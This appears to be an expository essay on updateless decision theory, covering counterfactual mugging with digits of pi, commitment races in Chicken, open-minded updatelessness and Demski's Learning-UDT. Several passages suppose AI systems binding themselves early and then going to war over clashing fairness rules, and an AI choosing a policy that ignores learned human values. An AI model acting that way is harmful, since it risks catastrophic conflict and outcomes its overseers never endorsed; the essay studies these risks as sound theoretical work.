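Demski offers a partial criterion in *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018). In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent that ignores what it knows about the box itself gains, leaving with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Demski calls this *all-upside* updatelessness. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays loses $100, and any gain goes to a possible self that it no longer believes is real. Whether this *mixed-upside* exchange is good depends on the probability that the prior assigned to that other self.

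A reader objected that both cases involve different possible selves, because an agent that reliably takes one box is never the agent that finds the box empty. Demski agreed and restated the distinction. An all-upside choice replaces some possible worlds with others that are definitely better, while a mixed-upside choice is a gamble on which worlds are likely. The distinction matters more for mathematics than for coins, because an inductor's early probabilities are close to arbitrary and an all-upside choice is right whatever they are.

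Real cases may not fit Demski's distinction so clearly. If the agent is unsure whether the predictor will respond to its policy, taking one box is a gamble, because the agent could lose $1,000 and gain nothing. Taking one box is still the better policy if the chance of a response is above 0.1%. The distinction is most useful for identifying gambles that are worth taking under almost any prior.

It does not help much with pi. Demski would like the agent to be ignorant enough to pay, but not so ignorant that it misunderstands the problem and acts randomly. He sees no clear boundary between the two. He suggests using one mechanism with strong guarantees for the all-upside cases and a weaker, messier one for the rest.

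Another reader argued that an agent can't be only partly updateless in mixed-upside cases, because reflective stability requires complete updatelessness. Garrabrant gives a related example in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. An inductor-based agent that expects to take $10 over $5 whatever the result of a calculation may want to commit now to taking the $5, because others respond to what it would do. Demski answers that reflective stability and uncertainty about mathematics may be incompatible, in which case theorists would have to find another way to get what they wanted from stability.

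One could also give up logical updatelessness altogether. A commenter on Soto's 2024 essay proposed that agents should set aside observations but always update on what they compute. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would lose money in muggings based on pi, but the commenter doubted that these are common and thought the problems created by logical updatelessness were worse. Soto answered that the line between computing and observing is not sharp, and that rival agents might not give up the advantages of setting mathematics aside. The proposal also does badly in Agent Simulates Predictor, which involves no mugging. The agent there learns the prediction by computing it, so an agent that updates on all its computations takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

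### Worlds with different arithmetic

A deeper objection is that it is unclear what would have happened if an even digit had been odd. On the orthodox account, which Williamson discusses in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, every conditional that begins with an impossible supposition is true. On this account, if the trillionth digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 and would also have paid nothing. An agent can't choose a policy by comparing such conditionals, because they are all true.

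Soto defends talk of impossible worlds, but he takes it to be about our beliefs. In *On the use of impossible worlds*, he imagines asking a mathematician what would have followed had Fermat's Last Theorem been false. Strictly speaking, everything would have followed, including 1 = 0, but she will say that certain strange elliptic curves would have existed, because she understands that the questioner wants to know how she reasons about the subject. According to Soto, no privileged boundary separates possible worlds from impossible ones, and nobody can fully formalize the impossible ones. If so, a mugging based on a digit of pi has no definite other branch. What happens in that branch depends on which mathematical beliefs someone keeps when imagining a different digit, and two people can choose differently without either being wrong.

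Decision theorists can't easily avoid impossible suppositions, though. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a robot that learns its own source code, believes it could do either X or Y, and does X. When it later simulates the code, it finds that the code always outputs X in that situation, so to suppose that it might have done Y was to suppose something mathematically false. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs a way to reason about the logically impossible.

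Suppose the digit is odd, so Omega has to work out what the agent would have done had it been even. If Omega had used a coin instead, it could simulate the agent and show it tails. But with a digit, the simulated agent may calculate it, find that it is odd, and realize that it is in a simulation. To prevent this, Omega would have to alter the simulated agent's calculation, and Soto knows of no principled way to decide which parts of a computation count as calculating the parity.

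Alex Appel, writing up a discussion with Demski, shows why this matters with an example of two agents that have the same beliefs about pi and the same rule for choosing. One calculates digits by obscure routes that Omega's alterations miss. When Omega simulates this agent, the agent still concludes that the digit is odd, decides that the request for money can't be real, and pays because paying will cost it nothing. The other uses standard methods, which Omega alters successfully, so it concludes that the digit is even, sees only a loss, and refuses. Omega then gives the first agent $10,000 and the second nothing. Appel considers this unfair in the sense that tiling theorems exclude, because the reward depends on how an agent thinks and not on what it does.

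A reply to Appel points out that Omega does not need any such tampering. Suppose nobody can learn anything about the digit at first, but everybody can compute it later. At the start, while Omega is as ignorant as everyone else, it estimates how likely the agent is to pay $1 if the digit is odd. If the digit turns out to be even, Omega pays the agent $10 with that probability. If it is odd, the agent can choose whether to pay the $1. An agent that reliably pays expects to gain $4.50. Appel's objection therefore applies to one way of making the prediction, and logical updatelessness can still benefit an agent when predictors form their expectations early.

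How Omega picks the digit can also matter. In the discussion of Demski's two types, a reader imagined an Omega that searches for complicated falsehoods and promises rewards if they are true. An agent that knows this should never pay, however unsure it is about the mathematics. But suppose Omega picks a position in pi at random and rewards agents whose general policy is to pay when the digit is even. About half of the positions hold odd digits, so this policy is worth about $4,950. The agent can calculate this without imagining that any digit is different, because its uncertainty is about which position Omega would pick.

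Appel concludes that, before selecting a policy, an agent should compute everything that stays the same in the predictor's version of the other branch. Demski and colleagues reached the same view about practice tosses of a biased coin, and hope an inductor with the right extra constraints would apply it to mathematics. Such an inductor would act on its later, better beliefs except where it had a reason not to, so its bad early prior would do less harm.

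Demski and colleagues have not yet worked out how to build one. An agent that thinks for longer changes its beliefs in ways that a list of observations doesn't capture, so they treat its entire later belief state as the observation. But a sentence describing that state is far longer than any sentence to which the agent has yet assigned a probability, so the agent can't weigh possible later states against each other. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that gives such sentences coherent probabilities. The agent would also need sensible beliefs about the consequences of acting in a certain way in each of those states, and Demski and colleagues only conjecture that a few further constraints would supply them.

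## Weighing commitment against information when other agents respond

The trade-off that Soto's 2024 essay describes for digits of pi arises for any information that could change how an agent acts. If an agent lets its action depend on the information, it can choose an action that suits the facts. But others who foresee this can exploit it by behaving in whatever way makes the response they want the agent's best one.

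An agent doesn't have to trade commitment against information when nobody responds to its policy, or when it knows exactly when each fact will be useful. Soto imagines an agent that expects to need the trillionth digit of pi only if a quiz-show host asks about its parity. It could plan to compute the digit during the show, answer, and then forget the digit, and it would still pay Omega in a mugging based on that digit. But agents usually don't know which situations they will face or which facts will matter in them.

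### A game of Chicken

Soto illustrates the conflict with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose a driver's payoff is −10 for a crash, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, and 2 for going straight while the other swerves. With probability *q*, the agent faces an opponent who never swerves. Otherwise, the opponent is a predictor who works out in advance what the agent will do and swerves only if the agent is committed to going straight.

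An updateful agent watches its opponent and responds, going straight if she yields and yielding if she goes straight. It never crashes. But a predictor knows that it will give way, so she goes straight too, and the agent loses 1 whichever kind of opponent it meets. An agent that always goes straight wins 2 from every predictor and loses 10 to everyone else, for an average of

> 2 × (1 − *q*) − 10 × *q* = 2 − 12*q*.

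Committing is therefore better than responding when *q* is below 1/4. On average, the committed agent gains 0.8 if one opponent in ten never yields. If three in ten never yield, it loses an average of 1.6 and would have done better to respond.

An agent could do better than either by yielding only to opponents who are truly committed.

| Policy | Opponent never yields | Opponent is a predictor | Average |
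|---|---|---|---|
| Always respond | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Always go straight | −10 | +2 | 2 − 12*q* |
| Yield only to the truly committed | −1 | +2 | 2 − 3*q* |

The agent can't tell a predictor from a stubborn driver just by watching her go straight, because a predictor who expects the agent to yield does the same. It has to know what she would have done if the agent had been committed, which requires knowing how she thinks.

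She also has a reason to hide this. If she can pass for a stubborn driver, she wins 2 instead of losing 1. Better still, she can become one if she makes herself unable to yield before looking at the agent. If every predictor did so, *q* would rise to 1 and the selective agent would lose 1 every time, which is no better than always responding. The agent could refuse to yield to anyone who bound herself in order to exploit it, but then it would also need to know her motives. An agent that always goes straight gives predictors no such reason to bind themselves, since doing so would only make them crash.

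### Commitment races

A predictor who binds herself before she looks has entered what *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) calls a commitment race. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to yield and give in to credible threats themselves. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate the outcome, as a driver in Chicken wins by throwing out her steering wheel where the other can see. Each therefore wants to commit a little sooner than the other, even though both would benefit if they both thought for longer first.

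"First" does not refer to clock time here. An agent has moved second if its choice takes account of the other's commitment, even if it only predicted that commitment. It can therefore lose its advantage merely by thinking. Trying to guess what a rival will do amounts to running a crude simulation of the rival, and even some elementary game theory may reveal that a rival in that position would be stubborn. Soto imagines a player who realizes this halfway through her deliberations and hurriedly commits to aggression before she can learn any more. (Wei Dai's dilemma over how long an agent should compute before choosing its policy comes from the same pressure.)

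Kokotajlo observes that becoming updateless is like making a whole set of commitments at once. Demski describes an encounter between two updateless agents as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that he had no way to bind himself.

The danger is that both sides commit without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies. One judges demands by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, two formulas for fair division that can give different answers. When they meet years later, each mistakes the other's reasonable request for bullying, and they go to war.

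Derek Parfit described a similar collision in 1984. Two people share an island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he is able to enslave the other. The other escapes by turning himself into someone who always ignores threats, since the man with the bomb has no reason to threaten someone he knows will ignore him. But one day the man with the bomb forgets this and threatens to set it off unless he is given a coconut. The other man ignores him, so he carries out the threat and kills them both.

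### Why two updateless agents can crash

Updateless agents do not necessarily avoid the race, even though they can act as a wiser earlier self would have wanted without having committed in advance. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), grants that this ability may prevent some foolish commitments, such as those an agent makes because it has not thought of a better option. But two updateless agents that each refuse to let their demands depend on the other's are still playing an ordinary game of Chicken, in which both choose at the same moment.

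Suppose that neither driver can predict the other, and that if both yield, neither gains or loses anything. A driver who thinks her opponent will go straight with probability *p* values going straight at 2 − 12*p* and yielding at −*p*. She goes straight if *p* is below 2/11, or about 18%. If one driver puts this probability at 5% and the other at 15%, both go straight and both lose 10.

Each driver chose the policy that scored best under her own prior. Their estimates were poor. To improve hers by studying her opponent, each driver would have had to let her choice depend on what the opponent would do, and she had refused to do that so that nobody could exploit her. Exact copies that knew they were copies would have a strong reason to avoid this outcome, since each would expect the other to go straight if it did. Agents with different priors can't count on making the same choice. DiGiovanni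 points out that even agents with the same ideal decision theory may model a problem differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts in their reasoning.

One reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested that a driver could refuse to look. A commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it, so a blindfold defeats an opponent who throws out her steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that refusing to simulate an opponent resembles committing to act on one's prior. If both drivers wear blindfolds, they are again choosing simultaneously, based on their priors. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally relied on a similar idea, that an agent should not simulate the other until it has made its own commitment. Its author then found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now hopes only that the proposal can stop slightly incompatible demands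 from escalating into disaster.

### Making aggression unprofitable

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who appears committed. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it, and the first considers $5 each fair. If the second insists on $6, the first agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The second then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so she gains nothing by insisting, however early she committed.

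The same method works in Chicken. Suppose the fair arrangement is to toss a coin for who yields, which is worth 0.5 to each driver. If the agent goes straight with probability *r* against an opponent committed to going straight, the opponent receives 2 − 12*r* on average. Setting *r* slightly above 1/8 gives her less than the coin toss would, so an opponent who predicts this will agree to the toss. But against an opponent who never yields whatever the agent does, the agent loses about 2.1 on average, instead of the 1 it would lose by always yielding.

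Whether that sacrifice is worth making depends on how many opponents choose by predicting the agent. DiGiovanni asks why anyone should be confident that they will. An agent that follows Yudkowsky's method refuses to adapt to other agents' demands, and those agents may refuse to adapt to its demands for the same reason. DiGiovanni still doesn't expect extreme demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones.

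Soto raised a related objection in the comments on Kokotajlo's post. An opponent could treat Yudkowsky the way he treats her, and punish him in proportion to how far his idea of fairness differs from hers. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents would play in a way that gives nobody a reason to try to outdo them in sophistication. Soto granted that a superintelligence could follow such a policy, but he saw no reason to think most superintelligences would agree on what is fair. Dai did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about this one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky said he was describing properties a solution should have and had no way to derive one from first principles.

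His method at least limits the damage. If two people disagree over whether one of them deserves $5 or $6, they fail to reach a deal about one time in six, which is much better than the war Kokotajlo describes. But the method does not specify how stubborn an agent should be towards those it cannot influence.

### Learning a fact and letting it change an act

In a comment on Soto's essay, Yudkowsky objected to its portrayal of updateless agents as afraid of information. He wrote that a rational agent should never need to remain ignorant unless somebody specifically punishes it for having learned something. For an updateless agent, learning means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted.

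Soto agreed. He said that his talk of fear had been something of a caricature for a general audience, and that an updateless agent may well choose a policy that makes an act depend on later information. He meant a trade-off between letting an act depend on a fact and making the act independent of it. The better choice depends on the agent's prior, so no rule that ignores the agent's beliefs can settle the question for every agent.

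Yudkowsky is right that knowledge need not harm an agent that has already chosen its policy, because an agent that knows a fact can still follow a policy that ignores it. The committed driver sees her opponent coming straight at her and keeps going, as her policy requires, so a predictor gains nothing from her having looked. As long as others respond to what the agent would do and not to what it knows, it has no reason to avoid learning more.

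But this doesn't help the agent choose the policy. Suppose two agents must choose between always going straight and always responding. One has a prior with *q* = 0.2, so it values going straight at −0.4 and commits to it. The other has a prior with *q* = 0.3, so it values going straight at −1.6 and responds. Even if both later learn exactly the same things about the driver in front of them, they will act differently. This supports Soto's claim that no single amount of updatelessness is right regardless of belief.

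Yudkowsky's reply does not fully address the fact that choosing a policy also takes thought. An agent with limited computing power still faces Dai's dilemma over how much to work out before choosing a policy. Soto's hurried player therefore has some reason to stop thinking, even though she could safely keep thinking once she had a policy.

Soto's argument does not show that all priors are equally good, because an agent can estimate the share of drivers who never yield more or less accurately. It could study many past games between strangers before setting its policy, and still refuse to let its choice depend on the particular opponent it meets. This would sensibly combine learning with commitment, provided that the drivers in those games were not being stubborn to influence later observers.

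We can't work out from the trade-off alone how often advanced agents would crash. Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences would converge on the same level of updatelessness, or that they would easily avoid commitment races. He argues that greater intelligence helps with a task of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but doesn't ensure success when the task is to beat a copy of oneself, so we can't assume that a superintelligence could solve any problem that looks hard to us. Smarter agents will find better ways both to cooperate and to cheat one another. He admits that the better cooperation could outweigh the better cheating, but asks for an argument that it will. DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but finds the usual reasons for confidence weak.

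### Putting dangerous information in a sandbox

One reader of Soto's essay proposed building agents that information cannot harm. Such an agent would act on a fact when doing so helped, and otherwise behave as if it did not know it. It might mark certain facts to ignore in certain situations. Soto suggested thinking of such designs as cognitive sandboxes, in which a sealed-off part of the agent examines information and decides what the rest of the agent may use.

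He argued that the original problem returns one level up, because something has to decide what leaves the sandbox. If that decision depends on everything the sandboxed part has learned, others can exploit the decision just as they could have exploited the act. If it does not depend on the information, the agent is being updateless about that information.

In Chicken, the sandboxed part might learn that the opponent is going straight and release this fact so the agent can avoid a crash. A predictor can foresee that as easily as she can foresee an ordinary driver giving way, so she goes straight and wins. If the sandbox never releases facts about opponents, the agent always goes straight and scores 2 − 12*q*. If it releases them only when the opponent is truly committed, the agent scores 2 − 3*q*, but the sandboxed part then has to tell the types apart, which is no easier than it would be without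 a sandbox.

Soto allowed that a sandbox, like Ngo's extra layers of policy selection, might still work for particular priors. For instance, an agent might notice that discoveries in some subjects are usually safe. Kokotajlo has suggested that an agent could keep improving its mathematical beliefs but wait to think in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it has found a good way of bargaining. The agent still has to use its prior to judge which subjects are safe, but it needs to know very little to see that studying chemistry is less likely to reveal a rival's demands than studying the rival.

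Soto also sees a compromise in policy selection, provided that the part of the agent that chooses policies keeps learning, but much more slowly than the part that carries them out. The slow part might recommend always going straight through a long series of games, even when the fast part predicts a crash. If enough opponents refuse to yield, the slow part will eventually raise its estimate of *q* and recommend responding instead. Until then, predictors who look only at the current policy will yield. More patient predictors could accept some crashes now to make the slow part change its recommendation later, so even this agent has to guess how patient its opponents are when deciding how slowly to learn.

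## Revising the prior when new possibilities or better arguments appear

The driver in Chicken had to estimate how many of her opponents never yield, but if she had never thought of such opponents, her starting prior would contain no estimate of them. *Awareness growth* means coming to conceive of a possibility that one's prior did not contain. An agent that commits early, perhaps because it is racing others to commit, has had less time to think and can expect more awareness growth later. UDT in its usual form does not cover this case, because the agent scores policies by a single distribution over the possibilities it could list at the start.

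*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes two ways an updateless agent can respond when it becomes aware of a new possibility. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the possibility and keeps to its plan. An *open-minded* agent works out what starting prior it should have had, given everything it can now conceive of, and re-ranks its policies by that prior, still without conditioning it on what the agent has observed. Macé and colleagues think it plausible that an agent should also reconsider its commitments when it discovers better principles for setting priors, but their formal model covers only new possibilities. The LessWrong reference entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the general aim as letting some probabilities change without fully updating on evidence.

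### The crazy predictor

As in UDT generally, the agent follows the policy π with the highest expected utility, which Macé and colleagues write as

> *U*(π) = Σ *p*(π → *o*) · *u*(*o*),

where *u*(*o*) is the utility of an outcome *o* and *p*(π → *o*) is its probability if the agent follows π. The probabilities belong to "time 0", the standpoint the agent adopted when it became updateless. If its awareness grows, the agent replaces *p* with the distribution it now thinks it should have had at time 0. It then follows the policy that scores highest among those consistent with what it has already done.

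Macé and colleagues apply this to a game of Chicken in which Alice's opponent perfectly predicts her policy and then moves first. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he goes straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor makes his best move given her policy, while a "crazy" one goes straight whatever she would do. The crazy predictor may still be rational, because he may have unusual preferences or a commitment to some idea of fairness that Alice has never come across.

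Suppose first that Alice knows about both types and gives the crazy type a probability of *c*. Always going straight has an expected value of −10*c*, and swerving whenever her opponent goes straight has an expected value of −1. She should therefore be willing to swerve if *c* is above 1/10.

Now suppose that she has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to go straight whatever happens, and she is certain that her opponent will swerve. When he goes straight, she realizes for the first time that he might be crazy.

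A closed-minded Alice keeps going straight, while an open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start. If she thinks she should divide probability equally among the types she can conceive of, her answer is 50%. Going straight is then worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. But she might think about how evolution could have produced such opponents and settle on 5%. Going straight is then worth −0.5, so she goes straight.

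An updateful Alice would swerve in both cases, because her opponent is already coming towards her and she loses 1 by swerving but 10 by going straight. The open-minded Alice who settles on 5% goes straight and accepts the crash, because normal predictors would have given way to an Alice with this policy. She has revised her prior over the kinds of opponent she could have faced, without updating on the one she sees.

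### Opponents who choose what to reveal

The closed-minded agent is dynamically consistent because it never departs from its original plan. If it learns a rule of the game that forbids the move it planned, however, it has to find another way to choose. The open-minded Alice who settles on 1/2 is not dynamically consistent, because she planned to go straight but swerved.

A normal predictor can take advantage of this. He foresees that if he goes straight, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he goes straight. Had she been closed-minded, he would have swerved, and she would have received 0 instead of −1. Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* if an adversary can gain by expanding the agent's awareness and the agent's revised policy does worse against that adversary than its old one.

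They also define a version of open-mindedness that avoids exploitation. Such an agent revises its policy after awareness growth unless the revision would make it exploitable. In this game it always goes straight. But once Alice believes that half of all predictors could have been crazy, she values that policy at −5. No agent can always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that looks best by its revised prior. Macé and colleagues prefer to follow the best policy and accept some exploitation. Their preference is reasonable in this example, where Alice would otherwise risk a loss of 10 to avoid a loss of 1. Open-mindedness also leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have. If she had known of both types from the start, she would have chosen the same policy, and normal predictors would still have gone straight at her.

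Kokotajlo, whose work on commitment races prompted the proposal, doubted that it solved the problem. An opponent who knows that Alice is open-minded can threaten her in a way she has never imagined. The threat makes her aware of a new possibility, so she revises her prior and gives in. The reply was that opponents can gain only by showing her possibilities she would have wanted to know about from the start.

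That reply seems inadequate because an opponent can choose which possibilities to reveal. Suppose Alice hasn't thought of either crazy predictors or later opponents who will study this game and swerve for a driver who never yields. The first possibility is a reason to swerve, and the second is a reason to go straight. Her opponent will mention only the first. Both are worth knowing about, but if Alice hears only of the first, she may choose worse than if she had heard of neither.

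An open-minded agent could respond by making itself closed-minded, but Macé and colleagues think it would want to only if at least one of three things were true: open-mindedness takes too much computation, the agent expects to end up with beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse, or others respond differently to closed-minded agents, perhaps because they are easier to predict. The third is quite likely in a world with many predictors. Even so, an updateful agent on the eve of a counterfactual mugging can calculate how much it stands to lose from its later choice, whereas Alice can't do this for crazy predictors she hasn't yet thought of and can at most suspect that someone will surprise her.

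### A mugging that never ends

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Demski gives a different reason for keeping the prior open to revision. He argues that an agent with a fixed prior may never properly learn what situation it is in, even if it could conceive of that situation from the start.

Demski imagines that Omega comes back every week with the same deal on the same coin flip. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100 every week, forever. Had it landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that starts from even odds values the policy of paying at $4,950 a week, so it never stops. By the hundredth week it has handed over $10,000. Demski suspects that many people who would pay once will by then feel foolish for subsidising a world that never existed, particularly if Omega used a digit of pi instead of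 a coin.

Several readers did not share this intuition. Dai thought UDT handled the case well, and another reader compared it to a single mugging with a recurring payment. If the value of money is linear, they are right that repetition changes nothing, since the possible gains grow in proportion to the losses. Demski came to think the example appeals only to people who already share his intuition.

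His second example is more persuasive. Suppose an agent's prior gives some weight to Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updateful behaviour for its own sake and richly reward any agent with the same policy as an updateful agent. The agent in fact lives on Earth, where Omega has just asked it for $100. If Earth and Lizard World had equal weight, refusing would score higher than paying whenever the lizards' reward was worth more than $4,950. If Lizard World had a weight of only 1%, the reward would have to exceed about $490,000. When the reward is large enough, the agent will refuse to pay Omega even if it has overwhelming evidence that it is on Earth.

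The usual claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging therefore assumes that nothing else in the prior interferes. Demski thinks this is a large assumption. Theorists generally write down a decision problem and give the agent a prior that matches it, but a real agent has to discover which problem it faces. To do that it needs a broad prior, which contains many worlds like the lizards'.

Dai objected that updateful agents face the same problem as UDT. An updateful agent might start with a high probability that a god who never intervenes in the world will reward it after death for not eating apples, and it would then avoid apples all its life. He suggested that the solution in both cases is a reasonable prior that gives such beings very little weight.

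Demski replied that an updateful agent has more ways to recover.

| Way to deal with a strange hypothesis | Updateful agent | Agent following UDT |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence against it | lowers the probability the agent acts on | leaves its weight in the prior unchanged |
| Prefer simpler hypotheses from the start | penalizes a god added to an otherwise ordinary world | may not penalize Lizard World much |
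| Have a teacher correct the agent's estimates of value | gives the agent more sensible expectations | leaves the hypothesis's weight in the prior unchanged |

He admits that the second row is debatable. If lizards reward updateful policies in many worlds at once, the hypothesis describing them need not mention Earth and can be quite short. But if utilities are bounded, spreading the rewards over so many worlds arguably leaves less to offer for behaviour on Earth. In the first row, no evidence bears on a god who never intervenes, so an updateful agent can't rule out that hypothesis either. Updating helps with hypotheses that predict something the agent can check, such as being surrounded by lizards. Such hypotheses are common enough that Demski seems right to think UDT has the harder problem.

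Another reader suggested that strange worlds cancel out. For every Lizard World that rewards refusal, there could be an Anti-Lizard World that rewards payment, and only an imbalance between them would affect the agent. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but he doubted that everything would cancel. Even a small imbalance can change the agent's decision. Suppose Lizard World has a weight of 1%, Anti-Lizard World has a weight of 0.9%, and both offer the same reward. The agent still refuses Omega once that reward exceeds about $4.9 million, which is ten times the amount needed without Anti-Lizard World.

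### Requiring the agent to learn

Demski tries to state what an agent should do instead. Let P₀ be its starting prior, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be what that prior would become if the agent updated on each observation. His condition, which he calls Learning-UDT, is that

> for every *n* there is a time *tₙ* after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility according to P*ₙ*.

An agent that meets this condition eventually acts as UDT would recommend from each of its belief states, including P₀, since the condition includes *n* = 0. These recommendations must therefore eventually agree.

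In the mugging that never ends, paying every week is best according to P₀, which gives heads a probability of one half. Once the agent has seen tails, it assigns heads a probability of zero, and refusing every week is best according to its new beliefs. No decision rule can follow both policies for ever. UDT can meet the condition only with a prior that limits how much behaviour in one branch can keep mattering to another, and Demski does not know whether such a prior can be rich enough for the agent to learn about problems like counterfactual mugging.

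He also offers a weaker condition, Eventual Learning, under which the agent at time *t* runs UDT from P*_f_*₍*ₜ*₎, where *f*(*t*) grows without limit. For example, an agent might always run UDT from the beliefs it held ten weeks earlier. If Omega tosses a fresh fair coin every week, this agent always pays on tails, because its ten-week-old beliefs do not include the result. If Omega instead reuses the result of a single toss that landed tails, the agent pays ten times and then stops.

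Stopping after ten payments has a cost when judged from before the toss. Omega would have matched only those ten payments on heads, so the agent's behaviour is worth ten times $4,950, or $49,500, while paying for a whole year would have been worth $257,400. The agent therefore has a reason to rewrite itself just before the toss.

Demski has an imaginary critic object that an agent that updates will want to rewrite itself, while an agent whose prior simply leaves out troublesome worlds is deluded unless reality leaves them out too. Demski grants, at least for the sake of argument, that reality does not rule out lizard worlds or endless muggings. He answers that a reason drawn from a prior is only as good as the prior. UDT looks optimal in textbook problems because the theorist has stipulated, for instance, that the coin really is fair. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that UDT can refuse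 to learn, although people who apply UDT to a problem tacitly assume that the agent has learned what the problem is. He does not claim that rationality requires agents to satisfy Eventual Learning.

### Puppies and rainbows

Demski then asks what prior to give an AI that follows UDT if its designers already know the correct human utility function. His imaginary critic recommends the designers' own prior, because a much broader one could make the AI serve worlds people don't believe in, and a much better informed one could make it miss trades they would endorse. But people don't know exactly what their prior is. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates, and the AI could find out which is right. If it gave each a fixed weight of one half and never updated on what it found, it might do something catastrophic by the standards of the correct one. So the designers would want it to update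 on this question, even if it was updateless about others. Demski thinks people are in much the same position as this AI. They are still working out which prior they endorse, so they should revise the one they use as they make progress.

One reader did not see why this required any updating. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation would reveal which is which. An agent following UDT will choose a policy of doing the computation and opening the envelope with the $100, or opening neither if it runs out of time. It benefits from the information without changing its prior.

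Demski answered with an example that he set out more fully in *Geometric UDT* (2025). The designers of a powerful AI know that humans ultimately value either puppies or rainbows, and they think each equally likely. Soon after they switch it on, the AI will be able to tell which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, while filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Filling it with the wrong one is worth nothing.

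Suppose first that each set of values concerns only the world in which it is correct. The policy of making whatever humans turn out to value is worth

> 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95,

which is better than any alternative. Here the reader is right, and UDT learns human values without difficulty.

But values may also concern other worlds. Demski calls such values *nosy neighbours*, a name he credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. If humans value puppies in this way, they want puppies to exist even in the world where humans value rainbows. Suppose humans in each world care about the other world exactly as much as their own. Making rainbows in both worlds is then worth 200 if rainbows are the right value and nothing otherwise, for an average of 100.

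| Policy | Values concern their own world | Values concern both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans do not value | 0 | 95 |

UDT now recommends making rainbows whatever the AI discovers about humans, so the AI will never make puppies, even though it will know within seconds that humans love them.

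Demski argues that someone's values can depend on what happens in a world that isn't real, because one world can contain information about another. Somebody in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, or mathematics might contain a description of the whole rainbow world. Anyone who cares about the patterns in an abstract system such as Conway's Game of Life, whether or not a computer ever runs it, already has values of this sort. Demski does not want to rule out such values by giving them a probability of zero, since human values may well be among them.

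A reader objected that always making rainbows is the right answer. If it makes no difference under either set of values which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, provided that the even odds express what people want. But if people have definite values and are unsure what they are, he thinks an AI that ignores the answer causes a catastrophe it could have avoided.

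Both are defensible. If humans value rainbows, always making them yields 200, against 100 for making what humans value. If humans value puppies, the figures are 0 and 90. Always making rainbows is a gamble with a slightly higher average and a much worse bad case, and someone who accepts expected utility from the starting prior has already agreed to take such gambles. To refuse this one, Demski needs some standard beyond that prior. (*Geometric UDT* gets one by treating the choice as a bargain between the two sets of values.)

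### What the revised prior should be

An open-minded agent has to know what prior it *should* have had, and Macé and colleagues take that prior as an input to their model. They mention a popular rule called *reverse Bayesianism*, under which an agent that conceives of something new keeps the ratios between its probabilities for the old possibilities. This rule does not determine what probability Alice should give the new type of predictor, because she had only one type in mind and so had no ratio between types to preserve.

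The rule isn't generally correct either. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, describes someone who thinks his friend Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and who then learns that there are two kinds of liberal. If he doesn't know how common these views are, he might reasonably give each of the four a probability of 1/4. He would then think Jan is twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, though he previously thought the two were equally likely.

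Pettigrew takes six arguments that people should update on evidence by conditioning and applies them to awareness growth, where they support three different norms. One of these, Anything Goes, imposes no constraint. Another, the Weak Reflection Principle, requires a person's present probabilities to be an average of those she might move to. It would let her go from 50% to 90%, provided that some other discovery would have taken her to 10%. Since one can always suppose that such a discovery was possible, the principle does not constrain what she actually does.

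The third norm, Conservatism, requires her to keep all her old probabilities. Pettigrew finds support for it only when the new possibilities subdivide old ones and she still treats her prior as authoritative. When she thinks of a possibility outside all those she had considered, these arguments support nothing stronger than Anything Goes. Alice is in this position, because a crazy predictor is not a kind of normal predictor. Whether she swerves depends on whether she assigns 5% or 50%, and none of the six arguments counts against either figure.

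Pettigrew describes something close to open-minded revision. He thinks people tend to abandon part of their prior when they realize that they would have started with different probabilities had they known of a possibility from the beginning. But he is describing what people do, and he denies that there are norms for when a prior *should* lose its authority.

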